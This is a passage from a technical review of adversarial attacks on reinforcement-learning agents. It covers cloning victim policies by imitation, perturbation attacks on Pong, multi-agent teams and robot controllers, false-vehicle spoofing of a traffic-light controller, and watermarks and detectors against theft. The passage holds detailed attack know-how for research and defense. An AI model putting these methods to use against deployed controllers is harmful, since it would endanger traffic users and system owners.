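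The researchers' explanation is that agents trained with the same algorithm have similar gradients. If so, the attacker could skip GAIL and use one of the 50 shadow agents from the first stage that were trained with the victim's algorithm, much as Huang and colleagues did. The fidelity test is evidence against skipping GAIL, because the copies behaved much more like the victim than shadow agents trained with the same algorithm did. But that test was in CartPole and the attack was in Pong, where nobody measured how closely the copies matched the victim's behavior.

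Tekgul and Asokan partly supply the missing comparison. They computed a mask, a single perturbation added to every frame, for one Pong agent and applied it to another agent trained independently with the same algorithm. At a budget of 0.2, the two agents chose the same action on 76% of the masked frames for PPO, 40% for A2C and 33% for DQN. Matching agents can therefore respond alike to a perturbation even if neither is a copy of the other. However, these figures also count frames on which both agents would have chosen that action without the mask, so they are not success rates. They also fit poorly with the table above, in which PPO had the lowest success rate of any matching pair.

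Against the PPO victim, identifying the algorithm and running GAIL gained the attacker almost nothing. Attacks using the copy succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 15% for attacks using an ACER agent trained from scratch. Each rate was based on 3,000 frames, so the difference could easily be chance.

The experiment also lacks a random-noise baseline. Noise might have done well, because the perturbation budget is three times the noise level that severely degraded Kos and Song's Pong agent. The ACER victim gives some reason to doubt this. Perturbations of the same size from the ACKTR and DQN surrogates fooled it on only 3.2% and 4.3% of frames, so it does not fail under every disturbance of that size. The 62% achieved with its copy must therefore depend largely on the direction of the perturbation. This is better evidence for the value of a good surrogate than Zhao and colleagues' Pong results,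 although it does not show whether a good surrogate has to be a copy. Chen and colleagues also do not report how much the attack reduced the victims' returns.

### Watermarks that a copy does not inherit

One way for an owner to prove that an agent was stolen is a watermark, a hidden behavior that the owner trains into the agent and can later look for in a suspected copy. In *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) identified an agent by its response to a secret sequence of states and demonstrated the idea on a CartPole DQN.

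Chen and colleagues built such watermarks into CartPole agents trained with A2C, PPO and DQN. They invented five states that never occur in the normal game and prescribed an action for each. During training, the agent earned one point for each prescribed action, while any other action ended the episode with a penalty. To check a suspected copy, the owner places it in these states and sees whether it keeps taking the prescribed actions. A deterministic agent that had never seen the states would get all five right by chance about once in 32 cases.

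The copies played CartPole as well as the watermarked agents but failed the watermark check for all three algorithms. This was to be expected, because the attacker records only normal play, which contains nothing about the secret states. A behavior clone, which requires neither GAIL nor knowledge of the victim's algorithm, would have lacked the watermark for the same reason.

In *Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) hid the mark in situations that do occur. They looked for "damage-free" states, in which the agent has no strong preference and can take any action without failing the task, and rewarded the agent for unusual choices there. To test a suspect agent, the owner starts it in these states, samples its actions 10,000 times, and compares their frequencies with those of the watermarked agent. The check recognized 96.7% of watermarked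 agents in CartPole and 100% in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. It wrongly flagged 4.2% and 1.6% of unmarked agents, respectively.

The watermark mostly survived further training and reduced weight precision. The researchers did not test it against imitation because they considered it impractical for a thief to train a new network on the agent's outputs, even though they had done something very similar in CartPole in their earlier paper. A copy might inherit the watermark if the recordings include enough of the chosen states, but nobody has tested this.

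Tekgul and Asokan use a weakness the victim agent already has as its fingerprint, so they don't need to change its training. They search for masks that make the victim choose wrong actions but do not have the same effect on independently trained agents. To check a suspect, they apply each of ten masks for 40 steps and measure how often the suspect and the victim choose the same action. If the two agents agree at least half the time for most of the masks, the method classifies the suspect as stolen.

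The method identified direct copies of the weights and flagged none of the independent agents. Further training did not hide a stolen agent in Pong. It often did in Ms. Pac-Man, but the agent usually also played much worse. A thief could escape detection in Pong by training the stolen DQN to resist perturbations, which cut the agreement to 4% without lowering its score.

Tekgul and Asokan had no good imitation copies, so they could not test whether such copies share the fingerprint. The test would also help in judging attacks, because it measures whether a perturbation computed on the victim works on its copy. An attacker needs a perturbation computed on the copy to work on the victim, but transfer in either direction depends on how much the two networks have in common.

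A watermark can also be detectable in normal operation and still be lost when the policy is cloned. Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, hide one in the small random variations that many robot policies add to their actions. They replace the ordinary noise with noise generated from a secret key and concentrated in a chosen frequency band, which they can detect in video of the moving robot. This leaves the action probabilities for any single observation unchanged. They discuss imitation as a way to remove the watermark but do not test it. A clone fitted to single steps would probably lose the watermark, because it would learn how much the actions vary but generate its own noise without the secret pattern.

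Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did test clones in *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)*, but of a different kind of agent, a language model that assigns parts of a task to other agents. When two candidates are about equally suitable, a secret key helps determine which one the model picks, so the watermark appears in the ordinary logs from which a thief would train a clone. The researchers could extract the watermark from clones at a rate of about 90% on tasks in the training data, but mostly below 30% on new tasks. This is probably because the key makes the choices look random, so a clone can memorize them for tasks it has seen but has no pattern to apply to others.

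## Copying a team of cooperating agents (2025)

When several agents work together, each usually sees and acts on only part of the scene, while the reward depends on what all of them do. In a StarCraft battle, for example, each soldier sees only what is nearby, but the team wins or loses as a whole. To copy such a team, an attacker needs a model of every agent. The attacker also has to decide which agents to disturb, because a wrong move far from the fighting may not hurt the team, and changing every agent's observations at once is easier to notice.

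Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed an attack called AdapAM in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*. (This is a different group from the one that cloned agents in 2020.) At each time step, AdapAM picks one agent and a harmful action for it, then alters that agent's observation to make it take the action.

### Picking an agent and a harmful action

A learned policy chooses an agent and an action based on the global state, which describes the whole scene rather than one agent's view. With ten agents and ten actions each, there are 100 combinations to choose from, so Chen and colleagues split the decision between two networks. The first network picks the agent, and the second uses the state and that agent's identity to pick the action. Both learn by reinforcement learning, and their reward is the negative of the team's reward.

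The threat model allows the attacker to control an agent's actions directly during training, as a driver can override a self-driving car. The printed algorithm does not use this control. At every training step, it delivers a perturbed observation to the real team, lets the team act, and records the reward. The selection policy therefore learns from what the team actually did and can learn to avoid actions that the perturbations fail to induce.

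This requires much more than watching the agents, because every training step queries the victim and the attacker also needs the reward and the global state. Chen and colleagues call the setting strictly black-box because the attacker never sees the agents' weights, but they set no limit on the number of training steps and do not report how many they used. The selection policy still needs the global state during the attack. AdapAM disturbs only one agent at a time, but it can pick a different one at every step, so the attacker must be able to alter every agent's observations.

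### The proxy agents

The gradients come from copies of the agents, which Chen and colleagues call proxies. They train these copies with MAGAIL, which extends GAIL to several agents and was introduced in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018). Each agent has its own copy and its own discriminator. The copies play together in the environment, so each one trains with other copies as teammates.

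Song and colleagues first trained their copies by behavior cloning, then fitted them to between 100 and 400 recorded episodes of 50 steps each, or 5,000 to 20,000 steps in total. In one task, an agent that cannot move must tell another which landmark to go to. On this task, a version of MAGAIL that assumes a shared reward performed as well as the original agents with 200 episodes, while plain behavior clones performed much worse even with 400. The comparison measured how well the copies played but did not measure how useful their gradients are to an attacker. Chen and colleagues did not test whether behavior clones would have worked as well, and they do not report how often their proxies chose the same actions as the real agents.

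An attacker can also use a copy without perturbing anything. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) trained a player that uses an imitation of its opponent to predict the next move and chooses its own move accordingly. In simulated sumo matches between humanoids, this player won 73% of the time, compared with 36% for the best earlier method.

### Carlini–Wagner optimization

FGSM and PGD look for the most damaging change within a fixed budget. The Carlini–Wagner method, which also comes from work on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. Let $Z(a \mid o)$ be the proxy's score for action $a$ before the network converts its scores into probabilities, and let $\tilde a$ be the harmful action. AdapAM looks for the altered observation $o'$ that minimizes

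$$\|o' - o\|_2 + f(o'), \qquad f(o') = \max\Big(\max_{a \ne \tilde a} Z(a \mid o') - Z(\tilde a \mid o'),\ 0\Big).$$

The first term is the size of the change. The second is how far the harmful action trails the best alternative, and it is zero once the harmful action catches up.

Suppose the proxy gives "attack" a score of 2.0 and "retreat" 1.4, and the attacker wants the agent to retreat. Without a perturbation, the sum is the gap between the scores, 0.6. If the best direction closes the gap by 5 per unit of distance, a change of size 0.12 is enough and lowers the sum to 0.12. But if the gap closes by only 0.5 per unit, the change has to be 1.2, which would raise the sum to 1.2. Minimizing the sum then leaves the observation unchanged, and the attack fails. The original method avoids this by multiplying $f$ by a constant and searching for the smallest constant that works. AdapAM's formula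 has no such constant, though its code may well include one.

AdapAM's formula also doesn't require the harmful action to score higher than the alternatives, so the optimizer can stop as soon as the scores are tied on the proxy. The real agent's decision boundary will be slightly different, so a perturbation that barely works on the proxy may easily fail on the agent. The original method has a setting that increases the required lead. On handwritten digits, raising it made nearly all perturbations transfer from one network to another.

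Chen and colleagues say the Carlini–Wagner method has a success rate of 100%. That figure can only apply to the proxy, the network whose gradients the attacker uses. They do not report how often the real agent took the intended action.

### Results in eight environments

The tests covered four StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two tasks in which agents navigate to landmarks. Chen and colleagues compared AdapAM with four other attacks:

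- MASafe adds random noise to the observations of all agents.
- AMCA searches for the most important agents and perturbs their observations to induce harmful actions.
- AMI directly controls the actions of one fixed agent.
- Lin, named after its first author, perturbs the observations of one fixed agent, using a variant of JSMA.

The table shows the team's reward under each attack, with its win rate in parentheses. The navigation tasks have no winner.

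| Environment | No attack | AdapAM | MASafe (noise) | AMCA | AMI | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 1c3s5z | 20 (100%) | 9.02 (0%) | 9.36 (0%) | 10.34 (0%) | 12.27 (17%) | 13.68 (25%) |
| StarCraft 8m | 20 (100%) | 9.57 (0%) | 11.08 (6%) | 12.36 (17%) | 13.30 (25%) | 14.56 (32%) |
| StarCraft bane_vs_bane | 20 (100%) | 13.21 (22%) | 12.25 (16%) | 14.63 (30%) | 15.52 (36%) | 16.02 (43%) |
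| StarCraft 27m_vs_30m | 19.24 (94%) | 13.87 (28%) | 13.19 (23%) | 14.94 (31%) | 15.68 (39%) | 16.78 (47%) |
| Football, counterattack | 5.21 (100%) | 0.56 (0%) | 0.59 (0%) | 0.69 (2%) | 0.95 (5%) | 1.08 (6%) |
| Football, 3 vs 1 | 5.43 (100%) | 0.99 (0%) | 1.07 (0%) | 1.21 (12%) | 1.37 (16%) | 1.67 (21%) |
| Navigation, spread | −546.99 | −1059.49 | −1056.90 | −1018.49 | −1006.24 | −968.30 |
| Navigation, reference | −9.72 | −38.80 | −37.71 | −36.61 | −36.82 | −35.08 |

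AdapAM did the most damage in six of the eight environments, and random noise did the most in the two with the largest teams. Across the eight environments, the team lost between 86% and 114% as much reward to noise as to AdapAM.

AdapAM achieved this with much less interference than noise. It disturbed one agent at a time, and its largest change to any input was between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the environment. Noise disturbed every agent, with changes of 0.31 to 0.40. The result shows that a targeted attack can be much smaller than an indiscriminate one, but it doesn't show whether the targeting comes from the proxies or the selection policy.

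AdapAM did more damage than AMI in all eight environments, probably because its selection policy can switch the attack to whichever agent matters most at the moment. Better perturbations cannot explain the difference, because AMI controls its agent outright and so never fails to induce the intended action.

Chen and colleagues did not run an ablation that isolates the effect of the proxies. One such test would keep the selection policy but replace the computed perturbation with random noise of the same size on the same agent. If the damage stayed the same, the attacker would not need the proxies. A second test would take the gradients from the real agents, which would show how much the attack loses by relying on proxies.

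AdapAM again did the most damage in the same six environments when the tests were repeated on teams trained with ROMANCE, a method that exposes a team to varied attacks during training. The extra training gave little protection against AdapAM. In both football scenarios, the ROMANCE-trained team even earned slightly less reward than the ordinary one (0.49 instead of 0.56, and 0.87 instead of 0.99).

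### How easy the attack is to detect

Chen and colleagues also ran a detector that predicts how likely each action is and flags unusual ones. Its F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. The score was 0.36 to 0.71 for AdapAM, 0.82 to 0.92 for noise, and 0.57 to 0.81 for the other three attacks.

The gap between AdapAM and noise may partly reflect how many agents each one disturbs. Suppose a detector judges each of 27 agents separately, catches 80% of the disturbed ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Its F1 score is 0.89 when the attacker disturbs all 27 agents, but only 0.52 when the attacker disturbs one, because false alarms then outnumber correct detections. AMI and Lin are fairer comparisons because they also attack a single agent. In the battle with 27 agents, the detector scored 0.65 against AMI, 0.62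 against Lin and 0.36 against AdapAM, so AdapAM does seem harder to detect.

### Making the agents disagree

AdapAM's attacker has far more access than most real attackers could expect. Andam and colleagues studied what an attacker can do with too little information to copy the agents' policies. In their Misalign attack, the attacker reads and alters the agents' observations but never sees their actions or rewards.

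Misalign exploits the fact that teammates need a consistent picture of the scene. In StarCraft, for example, soldiers do best when they all shoot at the same weak enemy, which requires them to agree on which enemy is weakest. The attacker first records observations and trains a network $g$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from those of its teammates, $o_{-i}$. For $n$ agents, the error is

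$$J(o) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| g(o_{-i}) - o_i \big\|^2.$$

Training makes this error small. The attacker then holds the weights of $g$ fixed and uses PGD to find perturbations within the budget that maximize the error. Each perturbation affects both sides of the comparison, because each agent's observation is also part of the input for predicting the others.

Suppose two soldiers both see enemy A with a health of 0.50 and enemy B with 0.48, so they agree that B is weaker. With a budget of 0.05, the error is largest when the attacker moves each value in opposite directions for the two soldiers. One may then see A at 0.45 and B at 0.53, and the other A at 0.55 and B at 0.43. They now shoot at different enemies, although both observations are plausible.

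The network contains no information about how the agents use their observations, so the attacker may waste part of the budget on inputs the agents ignore. Misalign also depends on the agents seeing some of the same things. In the warehouse tasks, it became more effective as the robots' field of view grew from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 squares.

### Disturbing the team without reading anything

The fixed pattern from the earlier comparison is the Hadamard attack, named after a type of matrix. All entries of a Hadamard matrix are +1 or −1, and any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The smallest one with four rows is

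$$\begin{pmatrix} + & + & + & + \\ + & - & + & - \\ + & + & - & - \\ + & - & - & + \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each agent receives a different row, multiplied by the budget, as its perturbation. With two agents, the attacker could reverse every sign of the first agent's perturbation to get the second's, but with three, at least two must share a sign on any given input. As a compromise, orthogonal rows make any two agents' errors point in opposite directions on half of the perturbed inputs.

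This arrangement probably matters little when observations are long, because random sign patterns are also nearly uncorrelated. For the 71 inputs in the smallest warehouse task, the correlation between two random patterns is typically only about 0.12. Hadamard still did more damage than noise throughout the warehouse and food-gathering tasks. This is more likely because it changes most inputs by the maximum allowed amount at every step, which uniform or Gaussian noise does not.

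### Where the copy still wins

Andam and colleagues compared both attacks with their imitation attack, which uses the copy fitted to 5,000 recorded steps. They measured the average return over the middle half of 50 episodes.

| Tasks | Number | How the imitation attack did |
|---|---|---|
| Food gathering | 10 | Ahead in 4; at least one of the other two attacks matched or beat it in 6 |
| Warehouse | 6 | Ahead in 1; about level in 5 |
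| StarCraft | 6 | Misalign beat it at many budgets in 5, but not in the battle between protoss teams |

The imitation attack thus had a clear lead in at most six of the 22 tasks, even though its attacker knew the most. In two of the StarCraft battles, Misalign beat the imitation attack at many budgets and did nearly as well as a white-box attack. The agents' own gradients were therefore considerably more useful there than the copy's, which suggests that the copy was poor, not that any perturbation would have worked equally well.

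Misalign was still strong when the attacker trained the network on only 1,000 steps, and using up to 100,000 did not consistently improve it. Andam and colleagues contrast this with the millions of samples that earlier methods needed. A comparison with their own imitation attack would be more informative, but they did not retrain the copied policy on only 1,000 steps. Predicting one agent's view from another's plausibly takes less data than learning a policy, since the views often contain the same information.

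Return may also understate the harm, because a team can still finish a task but take much longer to do it. In the food-gathering tasks, Misalign made episodes up to 286% longer at the largest budget, though at the smallest budget they ranged from 6% shorter to 34% longer.

The prediction network can also help choose which agents to disturb. Andam and colleagues applied Hadamard perturbations to the agents whose observations were easiest to predict. Compared with picking the same number of agents at random, this lowered the return by a further 11.5 percentage points on average in food gathering and by about 6 in the warehouse and in StarCraft. Random choice did more damage in 14 of the 84 combinations of task, budget and number of agents. AdapAM's selection policy may well choose better, though nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same team. AdapAM's policy has to learn from the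 team's rewards, whereas this method needs only observations.

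## Copying a traffic-signal controller from a partial view (2026)

AdapAM's attacker needs to see the whole scene, but Saleh and colleagues studied one who sees only a quarter of what the victim sees. The victim controls the traffic light at a junction, and the attacker sits beside one of the four roads leading to it. The attacker can add fake vehicles to the reported queue on that road, but cannot hide real ones or change the reports from the other roads. These limits on what the attacker can change mattered much more than its limited view.

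### The junction and its controller

The simulation models a real junction in Cologne. It is part of RESCO, a set of test scenarios with realistic city traffic, which Ault and Sharon (2021) published in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*. About 2,015 vehicles an hour approach the junction, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Joint Control of Traffic Light Signaling* (2023).

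Vehicles report their presence by radio. The controller receives two numbers derived from these reports for each of eight lanes: the queue length and how long the first vehicle has waited. Every ten seconds, it uses these 16 numbers to choose one of eight phases, which are combinations of green lights that do not conflict. When the phase changes, the lights are yellow for three of the ten seconds.

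Saleh and colleagues trained the controller with PPO. Without an attack, vehicles waited 5.3 seconds on average, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed timetable. Ault and Sharon had found PPO unstable at this junction, with an average wait of 26 seconds, so the controller could have been badly trained. The low waiting time makes it unlikely that the attack succeeded merely because the controller was already poor.

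### Cloning from four numbers

The attacker, on the north approach, records the four numbers for its own two lanes and the phase the controller chose. Saleh and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole phase, not just the color of its own light. They write the attacker's view as

$$o_K = m_K \odot o,$$

where $o$ is the full list of 16 numbers, $m_K$ is a mask of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The mask keeps the four north numbers and sets the other twelve to zero. A zero would normally mean an empty lane, but the copy sees these zeros in every example and so learns nothing from them.

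The attacker fits the copy by behavior cloning to two episodes of normal traffic, which is only 720 decisions if each episode covers one hour. On recordings held back for testing, the copy agreed with the controller on 79% of decisions, while a copy trained on all 16 numbers reached 99%. The partial view limits the copy because situations that require different phases can look the same from the north. For example, three vehicles may be waiting there whether the eastern road is full or empty.

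Still, 79% is much better than simple guessing would achieve. The controller changed phase at 82% of its decisions, so predicting that it would keep the current phase would have been right only 18% of the time. The north approach had a green light 46% of the time, so always predicting the same phase could not have been right much more than half the time. The copy must have learned something about how the controller responds to traffic, whereas it was uncertain whether Zhao and colleagues' Pong model had learned anything similar about its target.

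### Restricting PGD to feasible changes

The attacker uses PGD, the multi-step gradient method, to push the copy away from the phase it would have predicted from the honest report. After each step, the projection returns the perturbation $\delta$ to the feasible set

$$C = \{\delta : 0 \le \delta_i \le \varepsilon \text{ for the two north queues, and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for all other inputs}\}.$$

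The controller divides queue lengths by 40, so a budget of 0.25 allows ten false vehicles per lane, or 20 in total. Each of the ten PGD steps moves a queue by 1.5 vehicles. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the number of false vehicles reaches its limit at the seventh step. If it points downward from the start, the projection keeps the perturbation at zero. Therefore, the copy usually only determines whether to inflate each lane fully or not at all.

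Depending on the reporting system, the attacker could add ten false vehicles to a lane's report by taking over a roadside device that reports the whole queue, or by sending messages under several false identities. Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one authenticated vehicle could pass for ten.

### Comparable but not equivalent

The attacker with the partial view did about as much damage as an attacker whose copy used the full report. The table shows the average waiting time and its standard deviation over eight simulation runs.

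| Attacker's view | Agreement with the controller | 10 false vehicles per lane | 20 false vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| North approach only | 79% | 15.4 ± 0.4 s | 27.2 ± 1.0 s |
| Full report | 99% | 16.7 ± 1.0 s | 26.7 ± 2.1 s |

Saleh and colleagues call the two attacks "comparable" rather than equivalent because the attacks failed a formal test of equivalence. That test requires the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within a margin chosen in advance, here 2 seconds either way. An ordinary test that finds no difference does not show that two attacks are equally strong, since there may be too few runs to detect a difference.

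Over 16 runs with ten false vehicles per lane, the partial-view attack caused 1.5 seconds less waiting than the full-view attack (90% interval 0.7 to 2.3 seconds less). With twenty, it caused 1.2 seconds more (90% interval 0.1 seconds less to 2.4 seconds more). Both intervals extend slightly beyond the margin. So the partial view probably weakens the attack a little with ten false vehicles per lane, but hiding the other three roads does not protect the controller.

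### Always reporting the longest queue

Saleh and colleagues also tested attackers with no copy. One always adds the maximum number of false vehicles to both lanes, and another adds a random number. They tried two other ways of using the copy: JSMA, which picks the inputs with the strongest influence, and a rule that attacks only when the copy's preference between phases is weak. The last two columns show the average wait on the controlled lanes with ten false vehicles per lane.

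| Attack | Decisions attacked | Average wait, 10 per lane | Average wait, 20 per lane | Wait, north | Wait, other approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.3 s | 5.3 s | 2.2 s | 3.2 s |
| Copy with PGD | 77% | 15.4 s | 27.2 s | 1.7 s | 14.8 s |
| Copy with JSMA | 76% | 15.2 s | 27.7 s | 1.7 s | 14.7 s |
| Copy, weak preferences only | 4% | 5.2 s | 5.3 s | 2.0 s | 3.3 s |
| Maximum report, no copy | 100% | 17.5 s | 28.4 s | 2.1 s | 18.3 s |
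| Random inflation, no copy | 100% | 9.8 s | 16.2 s | 1.1 s | 9.2 s |

The maximum-report rule did at least as much damage as the copy at both budgets. This is because a gradient attack needs the copy mainly to find the sign of each change, and here the attacker can work out the sign without recording any decisions. The attacker can only report more vehicles, and a controller trained to shorten queues will tend to give a longer queue more green time.

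Attacking with the controller's own gradients achieved little more than attacking with the copy's. In a separate set of ten runs with ten false vehicles per lane, a white-box attack under the same limits raised the average wait to 17.0 seconds, and the attack using the copy raised it to 16.4 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. A white-box attack that could raise or lower any of the 16 numbers raised the wait to 56.4 seconds, worse than the fixed timetable. The feasible attacks never made the controller perform that badly, even with twenty false vehicles per lane.

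An attacker who can move 16 numbers up or down has 65,536 combinations of signs to choose from, so knowing the right direction should help much more. But a simple rule, such as reporting busy roads as empty and empty roads as full, might also do well there. Saleh and colleagues tested neither such a rule nor the copy without the limits, so we don't know how much of the 56 seconds depends on gradients.

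The results also show that random noise can be too weak a baseline. The wait was 5.6 seconds longer with the copy than with random inflation, but this difference may come mostly from random inflation's smaller average size. If the random number is equally likely to be anything from zero to the limit, random inflation adds on average half as many false vehicles as the maximum-report rule. With a limit of twenty, it would average ten per lane, and it raised the wait to 16.2 seconds, about the same as the copy did with a limit of ten.

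### Earlier attacks on traffic lights

A similar rule had already worked well in a very different test. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, simulated 493 vehicles in Monaco, where learned controllers ran 30 junctions. Thirty of the vehicles cooperated to shorten their own waits, and each could claim to be up to ten vehicles. Their average wait fell from 15.3 seconds when they reported honestly to 1.95 seconds when they always claimed to be ten. A reinforcement learning attack trained for a million steps reduced it to 1.15 seconds, so the simple rule achieved 94% of the improvement. Qu and colleagues attribute the learned attack's advantage to coordination, because cooperating vehicles on different roads sometimes compete for the same green light. Saleh and colleagues' attacker works alone, so it cannot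 coordinate in this way.

Huang, Wong and colleagues had also copied a traffic-signal controller in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020). Their victim, I-SIG, calculates its signal plans with a fixed algorithm instead of a learned policy. They fitted decision trees to 2,206 recorded plans and used them to choose false reports, which increased total delay by 19% to 23%. The copy was accurate enough that delay rose by only 1.5% when it ran the traffic light itself. But they did not compare the attack with a fixed rule, and they too could only add vehicles, so their results don't show that the attack needed the copy.

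I-SIG's vulnerability also shows that the problem is not specific to reinforcement learning. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) found in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* that false data from a single vehicle increased total delay by up to 68.1% in the system's default configuration. The vehicle falsely reported that it would arrive late, and the system kept a light green for it.

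### Who waits longer

Almost all of the added delay falls on the other roads. With ten false vehicles per lane, the copy-based attack raised the average wait on the other three approaches from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the north approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. (The overall average of 15.4 seconds is higher than both because it covers every vehicle in the simulated network, not just those on the eight controlled lanes.)

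The north approach had a green light 66% of the time under this attack, up from 46%. The controller also changed phase less often, so the share of time lost to yellow lights fell from 25% to 16%. The extra waiting therefore came from the controller giving green to the wrong road, not from erratic switching.

Saleh and colleagues argue that the copy still has two uses. It lets the attacker choose between disrupting traffic and favoring its own road, the north approach, by maximizing the probability of the phases that serve it. It also lets the attacker target 77% of decisions instead of all of them. The results do not demonstrate the first advantage because the paper does not compare the two objectives directly. All the effective attacks shifted delay to the other roads, and vehicles on the north approach waited least under random inflation, which uses no copy.

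The second advantage is small. An attacker without a copy could also skip some decisions, for instance while its own light is already green, but Saleh and colleagues did not test this. Using the copy to attack much more selectively failed. The controller rarely seemed close to choosing a different phase, so the rule of attacking only when its preference looked weak led to attacks on only 4% of decisions and caused no extra delay.

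### Other controllers and traffic levels

To check that the result didn't depend on one training run, Saleh and colleagues attacked five more PPO controllers trained with different random seeds. With ten false vehicles per lane, the copy-based attack raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, ranging from 10.0 to 13.3 seconds across controllers. All five were vulnerable, but less so than the controller in the main experiments. Saleh and colleagues did not report how the maximum-report rule performed against these five, so the finding that the copy is unnecessary comes from a single controller.

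The attack also worked with 20% less or 20% more traffic. Twenty false vehicles per lane added about 18 seconds to the average wait in both cases, compared with 22 seconds at normal traffic levels.

All these results come from one junction and one training algorithm. In a network of junctions, false reports at one could also affect its neighbors, which might spread the congestion or help contain it.

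### Checking whether reports are plausible

One defense is to compare vehicles' reports with roadside camera footage. Shen, Wan and colleagues tested a detector that does this on I-SIG in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. Beyond the cameras' range of about 90 meters, the detector estimates vehicles' positions from how drivers normally follow one another. It then recalculates the signal plan, leaving out each of the five most suspicious vehicles in turn, to see whether the expected delay falls. At a false-alarm rate of 7%, it caught at least 95% of attacks. It did worse when few vehicles sent reports, and Shen and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knew about it and adapted.

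Saleh and colleagues propose cheaper checks that use only the reports. A controller could check for inconsistencies between approaches, or reject a queue that grows faster than is physically possible. They have not tested either check and recommend doing so against an attacker who adapts to the defense.

A limit on how fast the reported vehicle count can grow would probably catch a crude attack. At 2,015 vehicles an hour, fewer than six reach the whole junction in ten seconds, so 20 new vehicles on one approach between two reports would be suspicious. But an attacker using the maximum-report rule could add the false vehicles gradually and then keep them. The copy-based attack might be easier to catch, because it removes the false vehicles at about a quarter of the decisions and then has to add them again.

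## Attacking robot controllers from recordings of safe behavior (2026)

Fan and colleagues studied an attacker who wants a robot to break its safety limits, preferably while it still seems to work well, whereas the traffic-signal attacker wanted the controller to do its job badly. The attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes in which a controller behaved safely. An owner might publish such recordings to help others train safe robots. The attacker also has a simulator of the task, including its rewards, but doesn't know which states count as unsafe.

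### Reward under a safety limit

In safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. The cost is positive when the agent breaks a safety rule and zero otherwise. Training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected discounted sums of reward and cost, and $d$ is the limit. A common method, PPO-Lagrangian, runs PPO on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and raises $\lambda$ for as long as the cost exceeds the limit.

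Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) pointed out a weakness of such agents in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. If a car is rewarded for driving fast, some policies that break the speed limit earn more reward than the best policy that obeys it. Liu and colleagues call these policies "tempting". Where they exist, the best safe policy has an expected cost of exactly $d$, the maximum allowed, so even a small disturbance can take it over the limit.

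### Why a wrong action is not enough

Most of the attacks described so far try to change the victim's action. For continuous actions, the most direct is the maximal action difference (MAD) attack by Zhang and colleagues, which looks for the perturbation that most shifts the victim's action distribution. When Liu and colleagues tried it on safe agents, it lowered the reward but did not raise the cost. In one task, where a car drives in a circle, it caused fewer violations than random noise. An attack can make an agent act wrongly without making it unsafe, for example by causing a car to brake for no reason rather than speed.

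Two other attacks worked much better. They used the victim's critics, networks that estimate future reward or cost, to find perturbations that maximize either the cost or the reward. In a task where a car drives along a corridor, both attacks raised the cost per episode from 0.16 to 184 and the reward from 561 to 625. But these attacks need the victim's gradients and critics. Fan and colleagues' attacker has neither, so it has to learn a substitute for the cost from the recordings.

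### Learning what the expert avoids

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a safety rule from the behavior of an agent that obeys it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) showed that rules learned this way can carry over to new agents with different bodies or rewards. The method looks for rewarding behavior that the agent could have chosen but did not, as Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. For example, if driving faster brings a higher reward but every recorded car stays below 1.5 meters per second, there is probably a speed limit.

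To find out what the expert avoids, the attacker needs something to compare it with. Fan and colleagues' attacker therefore trains an agent of its own, the learner, in the simulator. A network $\hat c$ gives each observation a score, and its training pushes the score toward −1 for the expert's observations and toward +1 for the learner's, with a squared error. If an observation has probability $p_E$ under the expert and $p_L$ under the learner, the score that minimizes this error is

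$$\hat c = \frac{p_L - p_E}{p_L + p_E}.$$

An observation that the learner makes three times as often as the expert gets a score of 0.5, and one that the expert never makes gets a score of 1.

In each round, the learner plays 20 episodes, the attacker updates the score, and the learner then trains to earn the task's reward while avoiding observations with positive scores. After two rounds, the attacker freezes the learner and uses it as the surrogate.

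Nothing in this surrogate's training rewards it for matching the victim's actions, so it is not a copy in the usual sense. It is closer to the surrogates that Huang and colleagues trained from scratch, except that it also avoids what the expert avoided. In the four tasks with 300-step episodes, it trains for only 12,000 steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained their PPO agents on walking tasks for at least two million. Fan and colleagues give no figure for how closely its actions match the victim's. It uses the same PPO-Lagrangian algorithm as most of the victims, which may help perturbations transfer.

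The score cannot distinguish unsafe observations from unusual ones. A clumsy learner gets into many harmless situations that a skilled expert never reaches. Kim and colleagues warn that the learned rules typically forbid everything the expert did not do, and they narrow the rules by using recordings from several tasks. Fan and colleagues use only one task. Confusing unusual with unsafe matters less to an attacker than to someone training a safe robot, because the attacker only needs the score to point toward danger often enough.

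### From the score to a perturbation

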